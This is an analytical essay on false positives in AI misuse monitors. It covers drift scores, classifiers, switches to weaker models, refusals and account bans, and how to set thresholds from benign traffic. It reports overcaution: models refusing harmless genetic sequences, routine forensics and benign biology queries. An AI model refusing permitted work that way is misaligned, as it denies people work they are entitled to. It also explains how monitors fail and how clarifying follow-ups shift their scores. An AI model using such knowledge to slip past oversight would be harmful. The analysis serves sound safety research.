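The first rate is for drift alone and the second is for the learned score, both from the test by Mishra and colleagues. The base rates are assumptions. They hardly affect the number of false alarms, because nearly all conversations are benign in every column, but they greatly affect precision.

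The lowest rate comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes classifiers built at Anthropic to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. That 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the false positive rate can't be much higher. If the classifiers catch 90% of this kind of harmful traffic, it makes up at most 0.05/0.9 = 0.056% of all traffic, or about one part in 1,800. Misuse of all kinds could be more common.

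### What the service does with a flag

The safeguards with published figures react to subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. They show what a user loses from a false alarm, but not how often a change of topic causes one.

Silent logging takes away some of the user's privacy. VKTR, a technology publication, reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect misuse that unfolds over several requests and partly to reduce false positives. Because the company keeps everyone's conversations, a better monitor would not reduce this loss of privacy. The loss matters most to businesses in regulated industries. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*, Anthropic plans to let business customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

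A warning also takes time and can be unpleasant. OpenAI tells some users that a request needs more safety checks, and offers them a faster model that may be less capable. An older version of the message reads, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". Someone who gets this learns that the company suspects them, but not which message was the reason. Recent activity on the account can also affect whether the warning appears.

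A user who is refused doesn't get an answer, and even when the average refusal rate is low, a few people may be refused often. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening 200 genetic sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to process 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and 57 of the 100 toxin stand-ins. A refusal therefore multiplied the odds that a sequence was a toxin stand-in by only 1.5, about as much as a drift flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two groups better, refusing 18 harmless sequences and 71 toxin stand-ins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Because the task was itself a safety check, each refusal also left a sequence unscreened.

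Developers and researchers made similar complaints about Claude Opus 4.7, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Such complaints show that false alarms happen, but we can't calculate how often without knowing how many requests went through normally.

### A weaker model

Anthropic's Claude Fable models usually pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, they would trigger in 50,000 of every million sessions. If 1,000 of the million were harmful, at least 98% of the affected sessions would be harmless.

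An average over all sessions is a poor guide to how often a security specialist runs into false alarms. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in initial testing Fable 5 declined routine work such as incident investigation and basic forensics.

The loss of quality is measurable. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Mythos scored 60.9% on 66 technical tasks and Fable scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened, yet the tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, the gap is about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, so chance may account for some of it.

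*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on another test, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of those it took over. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks were switched to the weaker model. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the switch may not explain the whole gap in pass rates.

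A false alarm does more harm when one thread covers several subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that after a switch, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Someone who asks a harmless question about a virus, gets switched, and then asks for help with a tax form will get that help from the weaker model. If they switch back, the safeguard may be triggered again because the virus question is still in the thread. Opening a new chat for the tax form avoids this.

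The safeguards also check files, search results and saved memories, so a user can trigger them with text they didn't type. Users may also pay for a false alarm, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology classifier stops. It charges separately for the weaker model's answer.

Whether any of this counts as a false positive depends on the definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 applies the term to uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and says that the classifiers will also block some benign uses out of caution. The company reports 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives than before, but that figure may leave out harmless work that it blocks on purpose, even though the result is the same for the person doing that work.

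### Human review and suspension

Human review costs the user privacy and the company staff time. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged conversation. With a million conversations and the assumed base rate of one in a thousand:

- At a false positive rate of 64.4%, there are 644,000 flags and 53,700 hours of work, or about 30 years for one full-time reviewer.
- At 1%, there are 10,900 flags and 910 hours.
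- At 0.05%, there are 1,400 flags and 117 hours.

With the first monitor, someone would read about 715 innocent people's conversations for each harmful one. A reviewer who sees so few real cases may also start dismissing flags without reading carefully, and could then miss some of the 900 harmful conversations the monitor detected.

A false alarm may also make the user wait. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews an account's activity, and that legitimate security work may occasionally trigger this.

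According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog article about OpenAI's coding tool, the tool sends requests flagged as suspicious to a less capable model. After several flags, it can send all of the user's requests there until the restriction lifts or the user resolves the flags through an access programme. The article also says that users have documented dozens of false positives in the tool's public code repository.

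The most severe response is to close the account. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives the 2024 figures, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest. For the second half of 2025, an earlier edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of bans, and the campaign No AI Lockout quotes Anthropic's appeal figures.

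| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The 10.6% figure isn't the false positive rate of a safety monitor, because Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service. Calculating that rate would also require the number of innocent accounts, which the company doesn't publish.

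The figures give a rough idea of how many people lost an account by mistake. The company reversed 42,000 bans in six months, but only 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. If the other bans were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, there were 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably far lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and many of the accounts may have belonged to automated programs. But some innocent people surely never appealed.

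### What a wrongly refused user can do next

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested what happens when an innocent user keeps talking after an unhelpful reply. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. In one, a user studying marketing asks how to set up an Instagram account that imitates Taylor Swift.

For each request, the researchers planned 15 conversations of two to six exchanges, 5,970 in all. A language model wrote the user's follow-ups according to the plan. In two-thirds of the conversations, at least one follow-up helped clarify the user's purpose. The researchers then scored 14 models against checklists of about 18 pieces of harmless information the user needed.

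The first reply covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. When the user stated the purpose at the outset, this rose to between 25% and 72%, so the models could have given more information in the first reply. Whole conversations covered 37.0% to 75.2% of the checklist when they included a clarification and 15.3% to 49.6% when they didn't. Most models did better in whole conversations than in a single reply to a fully explained request, which is unsurprising because the whole-conversation figures count everything the model supplied over several replies.

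For each kind of follow-up, the researchers also measured how many percentage points the next reply's checklist score was above or below the model's average.

| The user's next message | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| Explains the purpose | +16.4 |
| Asks again, with the purpose included | +14.9 |
| Asks a related question | +8.6 |
| Objects to the refusal | −7.1 |
| Hesitates ("Hmm, let me think") | −14.9 |
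| Acknowledges the reply ("I see, okay") | −16.1 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat a user who pauses as more suspicious than one who objects. A simpler explanation is that a user who says "I see, okay" hasn't asked for anything, so the model has little to add.

Asking a related question is a sensible way round a misunderstanding, but it may raise the drift score in a similarity heuristic because it moves away from the opening request. The marketing student might, for example, ask what makes Taylor Swift's Instagram voice so distinctive. An explanation that mentions a marketing course could have the same effect. Rewording the original request would probably keep the drift low, although it tells the model nothing new. A monitor that relied on drift could therefore penalise the messages that clear up a misunderstanding and ignore those that don't. This remains a hypothesis, because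 Zheng and colleagues did not measure similarity.

A user might also give up and ask about something unrelated. This could raise both the drift score and the refusal trend in the three-signal monitor that Mishra and colleagues designed, because the assistant refused the last request and answered the new one.

The experiment doesn't show how often real people choose any of these strategies, but the messages were plausible. Three people rated each message in a sample of 425, and at least two of the three found the message natural in 82.1% of cases.

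A service also can't simply tell its models to accept every explanation, because a person with bad intentions could offer the same ones as a legitimate user. When conversations included clarifications, the share containing a harmful reply rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the rise comes from scoring these conversations by the worst of several replies, while those without clarifications had only one reply, but the difference between the two models is still large.

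### Equal misuse, unequal burden

False alarms fall most heavily on people whose ordinary habits resemble what the monitor looks for. Suppose two groups each have 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and every conversation has four follow-ups. In benign conversations, the first group changes topic abruptly in 5% of follow-ups and the second in 20%, perhaps because of differences in culture, language or how people use threads. The monitor flags any conversation with an abrupt topic change, and catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations in each group.

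The chance that a benign conversation contains at least one pivot is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% in the first group and 1 − 0.80⁴ = 59.0% in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 18,531 | 58,981 |
| Precision | 0.48% | 0.15% |

The second group gets 76% of the false alarms, although both groups misuse the service equally often. Someone who saw only the flags might conclude that the second group was more dangerous and watch it more closely.

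Penalties that add up make the difference worse. If the service restricts an account after three flagged conversations, and each innocent user has ten conversations, it will restrict 28% of the first group and 99% of the second. This assumes that everyone in a group changes topic equally often. In reality, some people in both groups would do so much more often than others, and they would be restricted first.

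Anthropic has begun to consider signals of an account's trustworthiness when it decides what to block. This could protect people with a long record of harmless use. But if earlier false alarms count against them, each mistake would make the next more likely.

Some professionals can ask for an exemption. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, which paddo says is open only to organisations in the United States, and another for security specialists. A similar programme is hard to imagine for people who ask about a stain while planning a holiday, since they have no relevant profession to verify and may never learn why the monitor flagged them.

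### When many false alarms are worth it

A missed harmful conversation can cost far more than a false alarm, and the victim may be someone who has never used the service. Let M be the harm that acting on a correct flag prevents, and F the cost of acting on a false one. If p is the probability that a flagged conversation is harmful, acting on flags is worthwhile on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

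Equivalently, M must be more than F multiplied by (1 − p)/p, the number of false alarms per correct flag. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and 90% of harmful conversations are detected, this ratio is about 715 for drift alone, 170 for the learned score, 11 at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.6 at 0.05%.

So acting on drift alone is better than doing nothing if preventing one harmful conversation is worth more than 715 false alarms. But a service can also treat everyone as if the monitor had flagged them. This would stop the remaining 100 harmful conversations and affect the remaining 355,644 innocent ones, or about 3,556 for each additional harmful conversation stopped. If preventing one harmful conversation is worth more than 3,556 false alarms, restricting everyone is therefore better than using the drift score. Drift is the best of the three options only between 715 and 3,556,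 and even there a monitor that catches as many harmful conversations with fewer false alarms is better.

F is small when a flag only leads to a closer look. In an earlier version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues used a low-compute classifier to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Most of that 10% must have been harmless, but those users would have noticed nothing unless the second classifier flagged them too.

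Drift alone would be a poor first stage. At the threshold that detects 90% of harmful conversations, it would pass about 644,000 of a million conversations on to GPT-4o mini. At the price Mishra and colleagues give, reading these would cost $193, compared with $300 for the whole million. The service would save $107, but GPT-4o mini would never check 100 of the harmful conversations.

Many false alarms are also defensible when M is very large. Suppose one harmful conversation in a million leads to a $10 billion disaster, which switching the user to a weaker model would have prevented. The average harmful conversation then costs $10,000. If the switch costs an innocent user the equivalent of $1, M is 10,000 times F, and the rule leads to switching everyone.

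Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results became much less likely to trigger a switch, but the company still doesn't consider the model usable for professional biology research.

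Nobody knows how much harm a missed case of misuse would do, and a large enough guess will justify any number of false alarms. The harm from a false alarm is uncertain too. A biologist who loses access to the best model may lose weeks of work on a treatment, and patients would then wait longer for it.

Preventing catastrophe is also a much weaker reason for flagging drift than for restricting biology. The company restricted a few areas where misuse could be catastrophic, including biology and cybersecurity, and left people free to use the model for most other things. A drift score applies regardless of subject, so most of the conversations it flags would be about things like recipes, homework and tax forms, where there is no catastrophe to prevent.

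## How should a threshold be set from ordinary conversations?

A developer can set a threshold by deciding how much misuse the monitor should catch, or by deciding how many ordinary conversations it may flag. The second method is safer for ordinary users. In one test, it cut the share of benign conversations flagged from 80% to 5% or less with one monitor and from 100% to zero with another.

### Two ways to set a threshold

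Mishra and colleagues tested two versions of their learned score, the small neural network that combines drift with other signals. They trained the "adjusted" version to ignore clues about which kind of harm a conversation contains. The roughly 1,000 benign conversations came from ShareGPT, and a program generated the harmful ones from templates.

| Version | What the researchers fixed first | Threshold | Benign conversations flagged | Harmful test conversations caught |
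|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90% detection | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| Adjusted | 90% detection | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| Basic | At most 5% false positives | 0.774 | 5% or less | 64% |
| Adjusted | At most 5% false positives | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

The last two thresholds also met a stricter limit of 1%.

The order matters because each method fixes one rate, and the other follows from the resulting threshold. If a developer fixes the detection rate, the threshold depends only on how the harmful test conversations score, so unrealistic ones lead to false alarms for ordinary users. If the developer fixes the false positive rate on real benign conversations, unrealistic harmful examples only make the estimated detection rate wrong. The false positive rate is also easier to measure well, because benign conversations are plentiful, while known harmful ones are scarce and often artificial.

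The first method can fail badly. Mishra and colleagues used it to set an earlier threshold for the weighted sum of signals, choosing 0.018 to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in the collection where message counts alone separated them from the rest. The threshold seemed perfect on that collection, but it flagged all 120 of the ShareGPT conversations they tried it on.

Choosing the false positive rate first doesn't improve the monitor itself. At a threshold of 0.774, the basic version misses 36% of the harmful test conversations. Researchers also choose very different limits for the false positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that its false positive rate on ordinary traffic is at most 10%. That limit works for comparing monitors, but in a live service it could produce 100,000 false alarms per million benign conversations.

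The 100% detection in the last row of the table is doubtful. Raising the threshold can't catch more conversations from the same set, yet the adjusted version reportedly caught 90% at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492. The 90% may be a target the researchers set using a separate group of generated conversations, not a measured result. Even so, it would be strange for a tenth of that group to score below 0.476 when no conversation in another group from the same program scored below 0.492.

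The adjusted version's scores for the benign conversations also all fall in a narrow range, from 0.476 to 0.492. A shift of less than 0.02, perhaps from a new encoder, could therefore take a monitor from flagging none of these conversations to flagging all of them.

### Why detection on synthetic data may not carry over

Generated conversations can be too easy to recognise. When Mishra and colleagues reworded their templates and repeated an earlier experiment, the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829. Repeated phrases had probably raised the first score.

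They also tested two safety classifiers from other organisations. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.996 on the synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on the set with human-written misuse. Qwen3Guard did about equally well on both (0.992 and 0.997). A good result on synthetic conversations therefore doesn't show whether a monitor will also do well on human-written misuse.

Another reason for doubt is that the learned score performs poorly on kinds of harm missing from its training. When the researchers left one of the five kinds out of training at a time, the adjusted version's AUROC on the missing kind averaged 0.647.

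### What zero false alarms proves

Suppose a monitor flags none of 1,000 benign conversations. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of such a clean result in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. For 1,000 conversations, it means the true rate could easily be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%.

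A false alarm rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 false alarms in a million conversations. If 1,000 of those conversations were harmful and the monitor caught 900, more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, even though it made no mistakes in the test.

Mishra and colleagues set the adjusted version's threshold just above the highest benign score in the ShareGPT conversations, then counted false alarms on the same conversations, so the count had to be zero. The 0.3% limit still holds, because when a threshold is just above the highest of 1,000 scores, there is a 5% chance that more than 0.3% of similar conversations will exceed it. But new conversations would probably produce some false alarms eventually, at an average rate of about one in 1,000.

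To support a target of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged in their trial, a developer needs 3/0.0005 = 6,000 benign conversations without a single false alarm. Any false alarms increase the number needed:

| False alarms in the sample | Benign conversations needed to support a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 21,000 |
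| 10 | 34,000 |

Collecting more than the minimum would be sensible. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.04% meets the target, but it has only a 9% chance of raising no false alarms in 6,000 conversations.

### Which ordinary conversations?

These calculations assume that future conversations will resemble the sample. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows what can happen when they don't. Its monitor is the opposite of a drift monitor, because it flags an AI agent's email reply for being too similar to stored messages. Xiao scored 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allowed at most three false alarms. None of the replies was flagged, so by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate should have been at most 1.6%.

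The monitor flagged 7.8% of 192 new replies when one language model wrote them and 35.9% when another did. The replies involved the same four kinds of task, but Xiao had reworded the requests and changed the format of the stored messages.

The first 192 replies were not independent because they came from only 24 request templates. If we count templates instead of replies, the rule of three gives a limit of 12.5%. The 35.9% is still far above that, so the new wording or format must have mattered too. A chatbot company would have a similar problem if a few heavy users supplied most of its benign sample.

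The subject of the benign conversations may matter as well. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, July 2026) describes a scam detector that flagged 4 of 150 benign conversations (2.7%), most of them general dialogue. The researchers then wrote 76 benign conversations that begin the way scams often do, for example with a text to a wrong number or a relative asking for money. The detector flagged 5 of these (6.6%). With so few false alarms, the difference could be due to chance.

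However, 15 of the 150 conversations were look-alikes that the researchers had also written, and their error analysis suggests that all four false alarms came from these. If so, the detector flagged 9 of all 91 look-alikes (10%) but none of the 135 general dialogues, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who tested only on the general dialogues would have seen no false alarms.

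Harmless conversations that change topic, switch language or include very short follow-ups can resemble the drift a monitor is meant to detect, so the benign sample used to set its threshold needs to include plenty of them.

The ShareGPT sample has a related weakness, because Mishra and colleagues removed conversations that contained certain unsafe keywords. This filter keeps some real misuse out of a sample that should be benign, but it can also remove innocent conversations that a monitor is especially likely to flag, such as a discussion of a poisoning in a detective novel. The false positive rate could therefore be higher on unfiltered traffic. The sample also includes only conversations with 2 to 16 user messages, so it provides little evidence about very long threads.

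The same threshold can flag quite different shares of messages in two large public collections. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets thresholds that flag 1% of 10,000 first messages from WildChat. Those thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Flagging only 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M messages required stricter thresholds, which flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages. With its stricter threshold, one monitor let through 270 of 344 test requests instead of 162. First messages can't be used to calibrate a drift score, because there are no earlier messages to compare them with.

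### A procedure for a benign baseline

A company could avoid most of these problems by measuring its own ordinary traffic:

1. Draw whole conversations at random from each combination of task, language and interface. Include long threads, apply no keyword filter, and limit how many conversations come from any one person.
2. Have at least two people label the follow-ups in part of the sample. They should read the whole conversation without seeing the monitor's scores, and use separate labels for pivots, for new requests on the same subject, and for messages that depend on what came before.
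3. Have reviewers read the conversations with the highest scores, and remove one only if two reviewers independently judge it harmful.
4. Publish the percentiles of cosine similarity for each label, along with the encoder and whether the comparison is with the previous message or the opening one.
5. Choose the threshold using half of the people in the sample. Then measure the false positive rate on the other half, and publish it for each group with its margin of error.
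6. Repeat the measurements after any change to the encoder, the assistant or the interface.

Other developers could use the percentiles to predict false alarms before they build anything. If 5% of messages that continue a subject have a cosine below 0.15, a rule that flags values below 0.15 will flag 5% of those messages. The separate labels would show how many false alarms come from pivots and how many from short follow-ups like "give me 20 more".

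Annotators often disagree about where a topic changes, so the company should publish their disagreements instead of making them agree. It should also keep topic labelling separate from the search for misuse, because people who are looking for wrongdoing may see it where there is none. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 people to judge whether conversations were scams. The participants correctly identified 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the innocent conversations. If reviewers removed every conversation that worried them, they would also remove many of the false alarms the company was trying to count.

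False-alarm rates for each group matter because an average can hide a monitor's complete failure for some people. At its default threshold, the monitor that Xiao tested flagged 51% of one model's legitimate replies. It flagged all 48 replies in which the user had asked for a quotation, but none of the 48 plain acknowledgements. Similarly, a drift monitor might flag 1% of ordinary conversations overall but 30% of those with people who switch between English and Persian.

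Measuring every group takes a large sample. Four tasks, five languages and two interfaces make 40 groups. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1% in each group, the company would need at least 300 conversations per group, or 12,000 in all. For 0.05%, it would need 240,000 in all. But a program can score all of them, so people only have to read the labelled part and the highest-scoring conversations.

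### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Setting the threshold well can't make up for a signal that barely distinguishes harmful conversations from benign ones. Monitors that read the whole conversation have more information for telling the two apart. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TurnGate, a language model that reads the conversation so far and the assistant's next reply, then passes or blocks that reply before the user sees it. The researchers trained TurnGate to block the first reply that would complete what someone needs to cause harm, and to pass earlier ones.

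The monitor TurnGate was tested on generated conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The benign conversations use much of the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. In one example, someone asks three questions about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking. TurnGate passed all three replies, while three other monitors each blocked a different reply.

Overall, TurnGate blocked 16.6% of the benign conversations and missed 17.7% of the harmful ones. It stopped 41.4% of the harmful ones at the right reply and 40.9% too early. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.2% of the benign conversations but missed 99.8% of the harmful ones, so a low false positive rate alone does not show that a detector is useful.

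TurnGate's false positive rate also depended on its training. A version trained on chemistry blocked 2.6% of the benign chemistry conversations, while one trained on cybersecurity blocked 26.1% of them. These percentages are less certain than they would be if each conversation had started from a different question. The researchers generated 20 conversations from each starting question, and the main test covered only about 60 benign questions.

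Hu and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 2.8% of safe conversations, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 5.8% on the same test. The detector also missed fewer harmful conversations than Claude, which caught 78.3% of them. The 2.8% rate doesn't prove that the detector is better than TurnGate, because most of the safe conversations in the test were general chats rather than close matches for harmful ones.

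A rate of 2.8% would still mean 28,000 false alarms per million benign conversations. A developer could raise the threshold until the detector flagged none of the 8,182 safe conversations in the test. By the rule of three, that would support a false-alarm rate below 0.04% for similar traffic. With the higher threshold, the detector would also catch less misuse.

The two monitors need different amounts of computing. TurnGate has 4 billion parameters and fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip. Shen and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible but give no timing. TurnGate rereads the whole conversation before every reply, so over ten exchanges of equal length it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 exchanges' worth of text.

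The detector from Hu and colleagues uses a much smaller encoder, with 278 million parameters, and processes each message separately before relating them. If it treated 24 messages of 256 tokens as one text, each layer of the encoder would compare about 38 million pairs of tokens. Processing them separately reduces that to about 1.6 million, plus a smaller amount of work to relate the messages. To limit computation, the detector uses only the last 24 messages and the first 256 tokens of each. In a WhatsApp thread that goes on for months, it would therefore miss anything harmful that came earlier, but an old, unrelated question also couldn't contribute to the user being flagged.

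A running summary can also reduce the number of tokens needed to monitor long conversations. For a collection of long romance scams, Adnan and colleagues estimate that rereading the full history every three messages would take about 2.1 million tokens per conversation, compared with 94,000 for their summaries. But in short conversations, with a median of 11 messages, the summaries took about twice as many tokens as the full history.

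Measuring drift may not be much faster in practice than running a safety classifier. In a conversation of eight exchanges, the three signals that Mishra and colleagues use took 73 milliseconds to calculate for each new user message, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to process a complete conversation of that length. In a conversation of 128 exchanges, the signals took 1.7 seconds per message, because the program recalculates them from the whole conversation each time.
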